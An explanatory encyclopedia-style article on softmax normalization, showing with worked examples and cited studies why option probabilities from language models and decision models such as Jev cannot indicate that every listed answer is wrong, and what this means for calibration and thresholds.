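# Softmax normalization and why option probabilities cannot say that every option is wrong

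## How does a language model come to give probabilities to a list of answers?

Softmax normalization turns a set of raw scores into probabilities, which are positive numbers that sum to one. It is the last step in almost every language model, and software often repeats it when a model has to pick from a fixed list, such as the options of an exam question or the departments that could handle a complaint. Each listed answer then gets a share of the total, which shows only how it compares with the other listed answers. Because the shares always sum to one, they cannot show that every answer is wrong. This limit is old, but it became more important in practice in September 2026, when companies began to sell models that return only probabilities and choices over options that the customer supplies, instead of text.

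### From raw scores to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them or more, as a candidate to come next. Such a score is a logit: a real number of any size, positive or negative, which means little by itself. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With logits z₁ to zₙ, candidate i gets the probability

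pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The ratio between two candidates' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the divisor cancels: pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). If one candidate's logit is about 0.69 higher than another's, it is twice as probable, however many other candidates there are.

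The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of human choice on this constant ratio in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). His choice axiom holds that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. For example, a diner who orders fish twice as often as steak will still do so when the kitchen adds a soup. Luce proved that, as long as no preference is absolute, the axiom gives each option a positive weight, and the chance of picking an option is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on offer. Writing each weight as exp(z) gives softmax. John Bridle, a British speech-recognition researcher, brought the formula into neural networks in 1990 and named it softmax because it is a soft version of taking the maximum. He wanted to interpret a classifying network's outputs as class probabilities, which suits problems where each input belongs to exactly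 one of a known set of classes.

### The model's normalization and the evaluator's

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and offers three options: A for Sydney, B for Melbourne and C for Perth. The right answer, Canberra, is not on the list. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose also that at the position where the answer belongs, the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.06, B 0.03 and C 0.01. The other 0.90 goes to the rest of the vocabulary, perhaps to tokens that would begin "Canberra" or "None".

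| Next token | exp(logit) | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Option probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Sydney) | 6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| B (Melbourne) | 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| C (Perth) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All other tokens together | 90 | 0.90 | discarded |

The model divides each token's exponentiated score by 100, the total over every token it could produce, to get next-token probabilities. The evaluator, meaning whoever wants a decision among the three cities, then normalizes again by keeping only the probabilities of the three letters and dividing each by their sum, 0.10. Sydney rises from 0.06 to 0.6, though the model has not changed. The 100 cancels, so the option probabilities are exactly what softmax would give if A, B and C were the only tokens.

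Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *AnyJev Technical Report*. AnyJev is an open-source program that gets decisions from ordinary language models. They call the number the evaluator divides by the "answer mass", which is the share of the model's own probability on the option tokens. It is 0.10 in the Australian example, but in practice it is often close to one. On a public benchmark of such decisions, every model they tested had a median answer mass of at least 0.995, but on a yes/no task about malicious prompts, the answer mass fell to 0.408 for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model.

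Older and smaller models did far worse. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) gave 26 small open models questions with four lettered options and added up the probabilities of the four letters. The sum was zero for 17 of the models. Rescaling still produced a top answer every time, because one of the four letters always has the highest probability, however tiny. A low answer mass can also come from a formatting fault rather than doubt about the answers. Zhang and colleagues traced one reading of 0.000 to a fault that made their program look for the answer at a position where the model would never have written it. The chosen options still looked plausible. These results do not settle whether the discarded part also holds usable information about a missing answer.

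Many users cannot see the probabilities a model gives to all possible tokens. For GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model, OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most probable tokens at each position, and none when the model reasons before it answers (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026, *JEV versus LLMs*). Anthropic reports no token probabilities.

### Three ways to read an answer

Reading the probabilities of the option letters, as above, takes the least computation of the methods for an ordinary language model. It needs a single pass and scores one token per option, however long the option is. But a letter's probability depends partly on the letter itself and its position in the list. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of lists of twenty options, the top answer changed on about 33% of the items, averaged over eleven models. The most probable letter can also correspond to a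 different answer from the one the same model would give in free text, which Khatun and Brown raise as an objection to the whole method.

An evaluator can instead score the full text of each answer. The model computes how probable "Sydney" is as a continuation of the question, then "Melbourne", then "Perth". For an answer of several tokens, the evaluator multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.18. Khatun and Brown describe this as the method of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program that counts the likeliest answer as the model's choice. A correct answer can lose because its wording takes more tokens, or rarer ones, and evaluators often correct for length. As before, the evaluator obtains probabilities over the list by dividing each likelihood by the total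 for the listed answers, which leaves out whatever probability the model would have given to "Canberra".

In the newest readout, a vendor handles both steps. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines the product, commonly called a decision model, by its interface. The caller sends a "state" (the text or data to judge) and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options. The model returns a probability distribution over exactly those options and no prose. Unlike an ordinary classifier, whose labels are set during training, a decision model takes a new list of options with every request.

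### Decision models and their question types

TypeSafe AI, a start-up, released Jev, the first decision model to draw wide attention, on 15 September 2026. Others followed within weeks. OpenAI previewed its Decisions API, a service built on GPT-6 Luna, on 29 September and made it generally available on 22 October (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化*, 2026). *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) compared Jev, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Liquid AI's d1, and found that all three accept similar requests and return probabilities that sum to one.

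TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm that a softmax produces its probabilities. Several open imitations document their method. Tang and Zheng report that the ones built on text-generating models restrict the ordinary softmax to the allowed answer tokens, which is the same normalization the evaluator uses. They also reviewed 28 early papers and found gains in speed and cost over older ways of reading label probabilities, but no accuracy advantage from the new interface itself.

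Writing for TypeSafe, which he founded, Almeida (2026) claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true of the form of the output, since every answer is one of the listed options, but the option may still be incorrect. Given the three Australian cities, a model with that guarantee has to return one of them, even if all three are wrong.

Under Luce's axiom, removing an option doesn't change the odds among the others. Softmax satisfies this for a fixed set of logits, but a decision model receives the list as part of its input, so a shorter list may produce different logits. Munot tested this by taking lists with several correct answers, removing the one with the highest probability and sending the rest again. On HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting passages, Jev would have given the next correct answer an average probability of 0.80 if the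 remaining options had kept their ratios, but it gave 0.67. Across the three models and three datasets, the gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.13, so the axiom holds only approximately.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists three types of question for Jev. A Choice picks from a list and returns a probability for each option. A Score places the input on a rubric, a scale with a worded description for each level. A Noul takes one statement and returns the probability that it is true, as a number between 0 and 1. This yes/no type has other names elsewhere. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes it as checking conditions and uses the name "predicate". TanStack's *Evaluate*, the documentation of a programming library that can call Jev, uses "boolean".

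A Choice over the Australian list of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth returns three probabilities that must sum to one. Three separate yes/no questions ("Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and so on) return three probabilities of "yes" that don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be low. Each yes/no question still divides a total of one, but between a statement and its denial, one of which must be right.

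### What callers do with the numbers

Most callers never look at the probabilities because their programs act on them directly. The simplest rule is a threshold. In an example from Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026), a personal blog's software acts on a comment when Jev puts the probability of spam above 0.8. Programs also use the probabilities to route messages. In an example from *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of a double charge and the model assigns the billing department a probability of 0.95. The program forwards the message automatically if the probability clears the threshold and otherwise hands it to a person, which is called deferral. Tang and Zheng found that systems that defer sent uncertain cases to a stronger model or a human reviewer, though many of the studies they read did not report where those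 cases went.

Some callers use the scores only to rank the options. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a hiring marketplace that scores 6,000 candidates for each vacancy with Jev and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. Scores that are all too high can still rank the candidates correctly, but they can also put too many candidates above a fixed threshold such as 0.8.

### Calibration, and the lists it presupposes

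A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. If it is, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are correct, so 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being correct. TypeSafe says it trains Jev to be calibrated, using a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers take the model's confidence in each answer, by which they normally mean the highest option probability on the list, and sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In every bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

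ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Take 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are correct, a gap of 0.05. The other forty average 0.65, and 22 are correct, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. On lists with exactly one correct answer, Munot measured errors from 0.01 to 0.14 for the three commercial models, depending on the model and the dataset. (Jev also returns a field named "confidence", which is a different number: TypeSafe computes it from the highest probability and the number of options. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that it adds almost nothing to the probability of the chosen option.)

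A model's ECE depends on the questions used to measure it. As Denney and DiGiuseppe point out, probabilities calibrated on one set of texts need not be calibrated on another. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a rare failure. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated whenever the right answer is on the list, but 2% of its lists lack the right answer, and it answers those with a confidence of 0.8. Its overall ECE is 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016, which most readers would call excellent, even though the model is wrong on every list in that 2%.

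Whether such lists turn up depends on how the caller wrote the options. A list is exhaustive if at least one answer on it must be correct, and exclusive if at most one can be. Probabilities that sum to one fit a list that is both. The forecasting site Metaculus uses multiple choice questions only when exactly one option will occur, as when one candidate wins a presidential election, so the forecasts must total 100% (*metaculus introduces multiple choice questions*). Munot's passages from HotpotQA are not exclusive, because two of them are usually needed to answer the question.

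Making sure that a list covers every possible answer is harder outside a test. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess*, a guide to choosing thresholds for the company's own decision model, uses complaints to an American consumer agency and seven categories such as mortgages and student loans. Of the 1,689,573 complaints in the archive, 61,686 concerned products outside the seven categories, and the guide removes them before the experiment. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a bank sorting its daily mail could not do the same, because it would have to know each letter's category before the model read it. OpenAI advises callers to add a fallback option such as "other" for such cases.

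The answers in the Australian list are mutually exclusive, since only one city is the capital, but they are not exhaustive, since Canberra is missing. Sydney's 0.6 is its share of the probability among three wrong answers, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept Sydney.

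## Why can option probabilities never say that every option is wrong?

Better training would not have stopped the program from accepting Sydney at 0.6. Even if a model puts 0.90 of its probability on Canberra, which is not on the list, the probabilities of the three listed cities are still rescaled to add up to one. This limit comes from the arithmetic, so it applies to every method that divides the scores on a list by their sum, whether the scores come from a language model, a decision model or a photograph classifier.

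### A floor under the highest probability

If n numbers sum to one, the largest is at least 1/n, because n numbers all smaller than 1/n would sum to less than one. So some option gets a probability of at least 0.5 on a list of two, 0.333 on a list of three and 0.05 on a list of twenty.

A threshold at or below 1/n therefore always accepts at least one option. As Munot notes, TypeSafe's documentation gives an example with three choices and a threshold of 0.25. At least one of the three always has a probability of 1/3 or more, so this threshold can never reject all three. The 1/n floor is lower for longer lists, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject all twenty options if each had a probability of 0.05. But the floor still prevents every option from having a probability close to zero, which would be correct if they were all wrong.

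The highest probability can also be far above the floor when every answer is bad. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026), which introduces a small decision model that can abstain, points out that an option only slightly less bad than the others gets most of the probability, because probabilities grow exponentially with differences in score. For example, if four wrong answers have logits of −7, −10, −10 and −10, the first gets a probability of 0.87.

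### The common level of the scores

If low logits mean a poor fit, a caller might expect to notice that all four are low. Softmax removes that information. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(c) Σ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and −1 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which total 10.48. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Subtracting ten from each logit gives −8, −9 and −11. The exponentials now total 0.00048, about 22,000 times less, but the probabilities do not change. The caller would therefore see the same probabilities even though the first set of options might include a good answer and the second might be entirely wrong.

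*Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (2023) proves this identity and uses it to replace any set of logits with an equivalent set whose first entry is zero. The probabilities for three options therefore give the caller only two independent numbers, the gaps between the logits. The caller can use these gaps to find the best answer on the list, but can't tell whether that answer is acceptable, because that requires comparing its score with a fixed level, and the probabilities don't preserve the absolute scores.

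Marín shows that training can leave the level undetermined too. When a model learns only by comparing the options on a list, the usual training losses depend only on the gaps between scores, so the data never push all the scores up or down together. An ordinary language model's training instead compares each token with the whole vocabulary, so its logit for "A" has a level relative to "Canberra" and everything else it could write. The evaluator discards that level by normalizing a second time.

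### A probability with a condition

When at most one answer can be correct, an option probability has one coherent reading: the probability that this answer is correct, given that one of the listed answers is. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, a set of consistency tests for decision models, defines the output of a Choice in just this way. To get the probability without the condition, the caller would need a second number:

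P(answer i is correct) = P(answer i is correct, given that the list contains the correct answer) × P(the list contains the correct answer)

A Choice returns only the first factor. *Jeva* (Li and Wang, 2026) argues that relative preference cannot show whether any candidate is acceptable, so it presents a decision model that estimates the second factor separately.

The Australian example shows how much the missing factor matters. Suppose a model's next-token probabilities are also its probabilities for the answers, ignoring formatting faults. The table compares the model's earlier state with one in which most of the probability falls on the three cities.

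| Answer | First state | Second state | Option probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0.90 | 0.10 | discarded |

The chance that the list contains the capital is 0.10 in the first state and 0.90 in the second. Multiplying Sydney's 0.6 by these chances recovers its original probabilities, 0.06 and 0.54. Suppose a program gains one point if it acts on the right city and loses one if it acts on a wrong one. Acting on Sydney scores an average of 0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88 points in the first state and 0.54 − 0.46 = +0.08 in the second. The program should therefore act only in the second state, but it receives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in both, so no threshold or other rule that uses only these three numbers can get both cases right.

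If the model were certain that the capital was Canberra, it would give zero probability to the capital being one of the listed cities. The conditional probability would then be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Softmax still returns a number, because exponentials are never exactly zero. In that case, Sydney's 0.6 describes how strongly the model would favor Sydney if the capital had to be one of the listed cities.

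When an evaluator scores full answers instead of letters, the discarded share is whatever their probabilities lack to reach one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) proves that their sum cannot exceed one, as long as no answer is the beginning of another. (A list with both "York" and "York Minster" breaks this rule, since every text that starts with the second also starts with the first.)

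Real models fit the conditional reading only roughly, because their odds shift with the list, as Munot found by removing options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that every option added to Jev's list moved the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by more than run-to-run noise. Options similar to the rival took probability from it, and the distortion grew each time the list doubled. Jev's probabilities therefore depend on the particular list even more than true conditional probabilities would.

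### How many answers should be correct?

The limit can also be derived without assuming that the answers exclude each other. Give each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not, and add these up. Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, write their tests of Jev this way: each list has three candidate results for a calculation, and the sum is 1 if the right result is among them and 0 otherwise. For someone who doesn't yet know which answers are correct, the expected value of each entry is the probability that the answer is correct. Expected values add, so

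P(answer 1 is correct) + … + P(answer n is correct) = expected number of correct answers on the list

Normalization sets the total on the left side to one for every list. That is right if exactly one answer is correct, or if the number of correct answers averages one across the possibilities, as with an even chance of two correct answers or none. In the first Australian state, the total should be 0.10.

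In some tasks, many lists have no correct option or more than one. In ECtHR, one of the datasets that Munot used, a model reads the facts of a human rights case and picks the violated articles from a list of ten. Of its 1,000 cases, 655 have one violated article, 153 have none and 192 have two to four. In MetaTool, where the model picks software tools for a request, 995 of 4,287 requests have no suitable tool and 497 need two. Option probabilities that add up to one therefore have the wrong total for about a third of the examples in each dataset.

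When several answers are correct, they must share a total probability of one, so a high probability for one leaves little for the others. Munot gave the three commercial decision models ten passages and asked which support an answer to the question "who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin?" A reader needs both players' birth dates, so two passages are correct and the probabilities should add up to two. Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93, which left at most 0.07 for Sharapova's, however useful it was. The other two models also gave Rubin's passage more than 0.90 and Sharapova's less than 0.10.

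Fixing the total at one helps when exactly one answer must be correct. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked a separate yes/no question about every label. The three probabilities of "yes" for each item should have summed to one. On average, they summed to 1.14 for Jev and 0.71 for the open language model Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities were read from its first token. A Choice over the same labels gives probabilities that sum to one by construction.

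### Could an even spread mean "none"?

A caller might hope to detect a missing answer from the shape of the distribution. If no option fits, perhaps the model will favour none of them. But Marín notes that equally bad options each receive 1/n, exactly as equally good ones do. Several quite different situations produce the same three thirds:

| Situation | Chance that each answer is correct | Expected number of correct answers | Option probabilities |
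|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is correct, with no clue which | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 each |
| All three are almost certainly correct | 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.33 each |
| All three are almost certainly wrong | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 each |
| The list has an even chance of containing the answer, with no clue which | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.33 each |

The caller should look for more evidence in the first case, accept all three answers in the second and reject all three in the third. A developer could train a model to spread its probability evenly whenever the list lacks a correct answer, but the caller still couldn't tell such a list from a hard question.

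The probabilities can also be uneven when every option is wrong. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes a hypothetical classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Given a photograph with one of each, it returns 0.5 and 0.5, though it might have given each animal 0.9 if it could score them separately. Given a cactus, it returns 0.15 and 0.85. These numbers are invented, but Munot measured similarly uneven results in real decision models, whose average confidences were 0.49 to 0.87 on lists that had no correct answer.

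Models also often fail to spread probability evenly when several options are correct. Munot gave the models lists of five identical copies of one correct answer, so each copy should have received a probability of 0.2. On average, the most probable copy received 17 to 79 percentage points more than the least probable one, depending on the model and dataset.

Some evidence supports using the shape of the option probabilities as a statistical clue that every option is wrong. Fakour and colleagues describe research in which deep networks gave lower confidence to inputs unlike their training data, and the researchers judged softmax confidence reasonably good at detecting such inputs under some conditions. Confidence may fall in a similar way when the right answer is missing from the list. The definition of an option probability does not guarantee this, so each model would have to be tested on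 each kind of list to find out how reliable the clue is.

### When a comparison is enough

Many tasks require only the best answer on the list or a ranking of the answers. The missing factor doesn't matter there, because a common shift in the logits never changes the order. It also doesn't matter when the list is exhaustive, as in an election forecast that names every candidate. The chance that the list contains a correct answer is then one, so the conditional and unconditional probabilities are equal. Li and colleagues report that Jev's developer warns users in its guidance that a Choice is relative to its options, while a yes/no question is absolute.

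It is risky for a program to act on the most probable option when the list might not contain the right one. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a system that matches a $100 payment to invoices it has retrieved. The right invoice may be missing because the search didn't find it or it doesn't exist. The system can still pick the closest invoice, but recording the payment against it assumes that it is the right one. A model that is good at comparing options may still be bad at rejecting them all. On simple arithmetic, Jev chose the right result on 99% of the lists that contained it but rejected only 7% of those that didn't, even with a "None" option.

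### Does calibration help?

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) notes that calibration concerns marginal properties, averaged over a collection of inputs, rather than those of each sample. If a vendor says its model is calibrated, but every list in the test contained the correct answer, the result gives no information about lists that lack it.

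Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on lists that contain the answer. A company sends it 1,000 lists, of which 900 contain the answer and 100 do not. The model gives a confidence of 0.8 to 300 of the 900, and 240 of those answers are correct. It also gives 0.8 to 50 of the other 100, and all 50 answers are wrong. So of the 350 answers at 0.8, 240 are correct, or 69%. If half of the company's lists lacked the answer and the model behaved the same way on each kind, the figure would drop to 32%. Accuracy at 0.8 thus falls from 80% on lists that contain the answer to 69% and 32% on the mixed sets, with no change to the model.

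The company could recalibrate on its own mixture of lists, but the correction would work only while the mixture stayed the same. If every list lacks the correct answer, no correction can work, because accuracy is zero and confidence with n options cannot fall below 1/n. Correction is also impossible for some mixtures. With two options per list, confidence is always at least 0.5, so if fewer than half of the lists contain the answer, average confidence must exceed accuracy.

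Even when every list contains the answer, good calibration doesn't ensure that a threshold will filter out errors. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others and can improve calibration. They then had the classifiers reject uncertain cases. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the classifiers had to reject nearly every image to keep the error rate among accepted images at 1%.

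### Which step of softmax causes the limit?

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents softmax's exponential and division as separate operations. The division alone prevents the probabilities from showing that every option is wrong. Without the exponential, dividing positive scores of 6, 3 and 1 by their total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give the same result. Division alone removes a factor shared by all the scores, while softmax removes a constant added to all of them.

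Keeping the exponential but dropping the division by the list's total allows every option to score low at once. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other answers. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, while −8, −9 and −11 all become less than 0.001. Softmax gave these two lists identical probabilities. (Whether 0.88 means an 88% chance of being correct depends on how the model learned its logits.) The exponential does exaggerate differences between logits, which is why a lead of three gave one of four wrong answers a probability of 0.87.

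Dividing by a total is harmless for a true/false question because exactly one option is correct, as normalization assumes. For the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the options are "true" and "false", so it is reasonable that one of them must get at least 0.5. A constant added to both logits still cancels, but there is no third possibility whose probability the caller could lose.

This holds only if the statement is either true or false. "The capital of Antarctica lies on the coast" may be neither, since Antarctica has no capital. The statement is false under Bertrand Russell's 1905 theory of descriptions, because it implies that the capital exists. P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that such statements are neither true nor false. If he is right, "true" and "false" are both wrong answers, but one of them still gets a probability of at least 0.5. The caller can avoid this by offering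 "true" and "not true", because "not true" also covers statements without a truth value.

A lack of evidence doesn't mean that every option is wrong. A customer either wants a refund or doesn't, even if the message never mentions one, and 0.5 is a sensible way to report that the text leaves this open. But if the caller asks whether a text supports or contradicts a claim, the text may do neither, and some of the items that Li and colleagues used have a third label, "neutral", for that case. The options "supported" and "not supported" would cover every case.

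## What do models report when no listed answer is correct?

With n options, normalization forces at least one to get a probability of 1/n or more, but it doesn't force high confidence. Whether a model spreads its probability out when every option is wrong depends on what it learned in training. Researchers test this by taking questions with known answers, removing every correct answer from the list and seeing how the model assigns probability to the remaining options.

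### Confidence after the correct answers are gone

Munot ran this test on three decision models in October 2026. Some lists kept the dataset's wrong options for the question, and others used random options from elsewhere in the dataset, most of them irrelevant. The table shows each model's average confidence.

| Options on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random tools | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
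| MetaTool, supplied wrong tools | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, random passages | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, supplied wrong passages | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ECtHR, cases with no violation | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

None of these averages is close to what an even spread would give. The supplied HotpotQA lists usually had eight passages left, so an even spread would have given each passage 0.125. The ECtHR lists had ten articles of the human rights convention, none violated, and the models gave one of them a probability above 0.8. Irrelevant options didn't reliably lower confidence. Jev's averages for random options were only 0.02 and 0.03 below those for the supplied ones.

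Average confidence gives only a minimum for how often a program would act on a wrong answer. Jev averaged 0.83 on the ECtHR lists. Since no probability exceeds one, its confidence must have been above 0.5 on at least 66% of them. A program that accepted any article above 0.5 would have recorded a violation for each of those lists, although none of the cases had one.

High confidence on these lists would matter less if confidence were much higher when a correct answer is present, because a caller could then set a threshold between the two levels. HotpotQA allows a rough comparison, because Munot also tested its lists with only the more probable of the two correct passages removed. The remaining correct passage then received an average probability of 0.66 from Jev, 0.68 from d1 and 0.60 from GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Average confidence on those lists was at least that high, because confidence is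 the highest probability on the list. With both correct passages removed, average confidence was 0.61, 0.67 and 0.65. The true gap may be larger, since the first three figures are only minimums, but a threshold seems unlikely to separate the two kinds of list cleanly.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) directly compared six models' confidence on multiple-choice questions about videos, with and without the correct answer listed. Confidence was again the highest probability after a softmax over the option letters. For all six models, the range of confidences without the correct answer largely overlapped the range with it. The models gave wrong answers nearly the same confidence as they had given the right ones.

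### Does low confidence give any warning?

Earlier work found that chat models' confidence carries some information about their errors. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested whether models give lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. On five question sets, they recorded the probability a model gave to the letter it chose, normalized over its whole vocabulary. Every list contained the correct answer, so whenever a model answered wrongly, a better option was available.

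The study used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that some threshold separates every right answer from every wrong one. In the study's 2024 version, the averages for 14 models ranged from 52% for Falcon 7B, a small open model, to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo. Eight models fell between 60% and 69%.

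More accurate models had a higher AUROC, but they weren't better calibrated. In a later version with 15 models, most gave probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers that were only about 60% correct. The probabilities overstated accuracy but still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues demonstrated this with a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and minus one or minus two for a wrong answer. They used 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability threshold, and having the models abstain below it raised the scores substantially.

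This result doesn't carry over to lists that lack the correct answer, because removing an answer changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 0.5, a close rival 0.4 and two other options 0.05 each. If the odds among the remaining options stay the same after the correct answer is removed, the rival's share becomes 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Confidence has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 although the list now contains only wrong answers. On an easier question, the correct answer might have 0.94 and the three others 0.02 each. Removing it leaves them with a third each, so confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.33. On the harder question, a threshold of 0.6 would reject the correct answer at 0.5, then accept the rival at 0.8 once the correct answer is removed.

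### A refusal instead of probabilities

In Munot's experiments, GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused to return probabilities. It refused for 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of random options (46%) and for 1,374 of the 25,695 lists of five copies of a correct answer (5%). Jev and d1 never refused.

Almost a third of the random lists included "none of the above", which is correct when all the other options are wrong. If the model refused only lists without that option, it refused 67% of them. The average confidences of 0.79 and 0.71 for random options in the table above cover only the lists that the model answered.

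The model gives no reason when it refuses. To look for one, Munot took a single refused request and sent seven variants, each with one change. The model answered when he replaced the question with one that a listed passage fitted. It also answered the original question when he added a fitting passage or a "none of the above" option. The refusal seems to have depended on whether any option could be correct. One request is weak evidence for a general rule, but the high refusal rate on irrelevant lists also supports it.

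A caller could treat a refusal as a rejection of the whole list. This would catch many irrelevant lists but would also reject some that contain a correct answer. It would be much less effective against plausible wrong options. Munot also sent the model 12,887 lists that held only a question's supplied wrong options, without "none of the above". Apart from the random lists and the identical copies, the model refused 3,792 lists in total. Even if all of those refusals had been for lists of supplied wrong options, the model would still have answered 71% of such lists. A search system usually returns passages that resemble the right one, so its failures would look more like the lists of supplied wrong options than the random lists.

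### What models write when both answers are wrong

A model that writes text can reject all the listed options in words. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) tested whether models available in August 2024 do so. One question asks for 59 + 63 and offers only 117 and 123. They counted an answer as a rejection if the model wrote that neither option was correct or gave the right result, 122.

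Every arithmetic question came with the instruction to respond only with A or B. In one version the researchers added a warning that the answer might not be among the options, in another they added "You must choose exactly one option", and in a third they added nothing. As a control, they also asked the questions with one correct option. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy with one correct option | Rejections with a warning | Rejections with nothing added | Rejections when told to choose |
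|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 65 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95 | 100 | 43 | 92 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 89 | 53 | 16 | 16 |

GPT-4o could do these sums, since it made no errors when the right result was listed, but it almost always chose a wrong result when the right one was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost nothing by default and almost everything after the warning, so it could recognise the problem but didn't mention it unless the prompt allowed for it. Oddly, the instruction to choose an option more than doubled Llama 3.1 405B's rejections. Góral and Wiśnios (2024) found the same pattern in *When All Options Are Wrong*, an earlier version of the study, and neither version explains it.

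The two Qwen rows compare the same model before and after alignment, which is further training on human preferences. The base model, trained only to continue text, rejected nearly every list. After alignment it usually picked a wrong result. Góral and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful can make it follow instructions too readily. Their results for another small model, DeepSeekMath-7B, complicate this explanation. With nothing added to the question, its rejection rate fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after training on preferences.

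The test's instruction to respond solely with A or B is a serious weakness. Read literally, it forbids rejecting both options, so a score of zero may reflect obedience more than judgement. In one comparison, removing the instruction without adding anything else raised the rejection rate from 9% to 84%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised scores sharply, though not in every case. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 but then answered 123.

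The kind of wrong option mattered too. When the researchers replaced the numbers with nouns such as "chocolate" and "airplane", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base Qwen model refused every time. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were no more likely to reject the list on medical questions, where a wrong answer could do harm. But GPT-4o, which had accepted nearly every false sum, often rejected the list on 50 questions whose options were plainly wrong or dangerous, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. It rejected 88% with nothing added to the prompt and 68% when told to choose.

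An evaluator who reads only the option probabilities of A and B would have missed all of these rejections, because the second normalization discards the part of the distribution that contains them. A decision model has no text output, so it can reject a list only by refusing the request or by choosing an option that the caller provided for that purpose.

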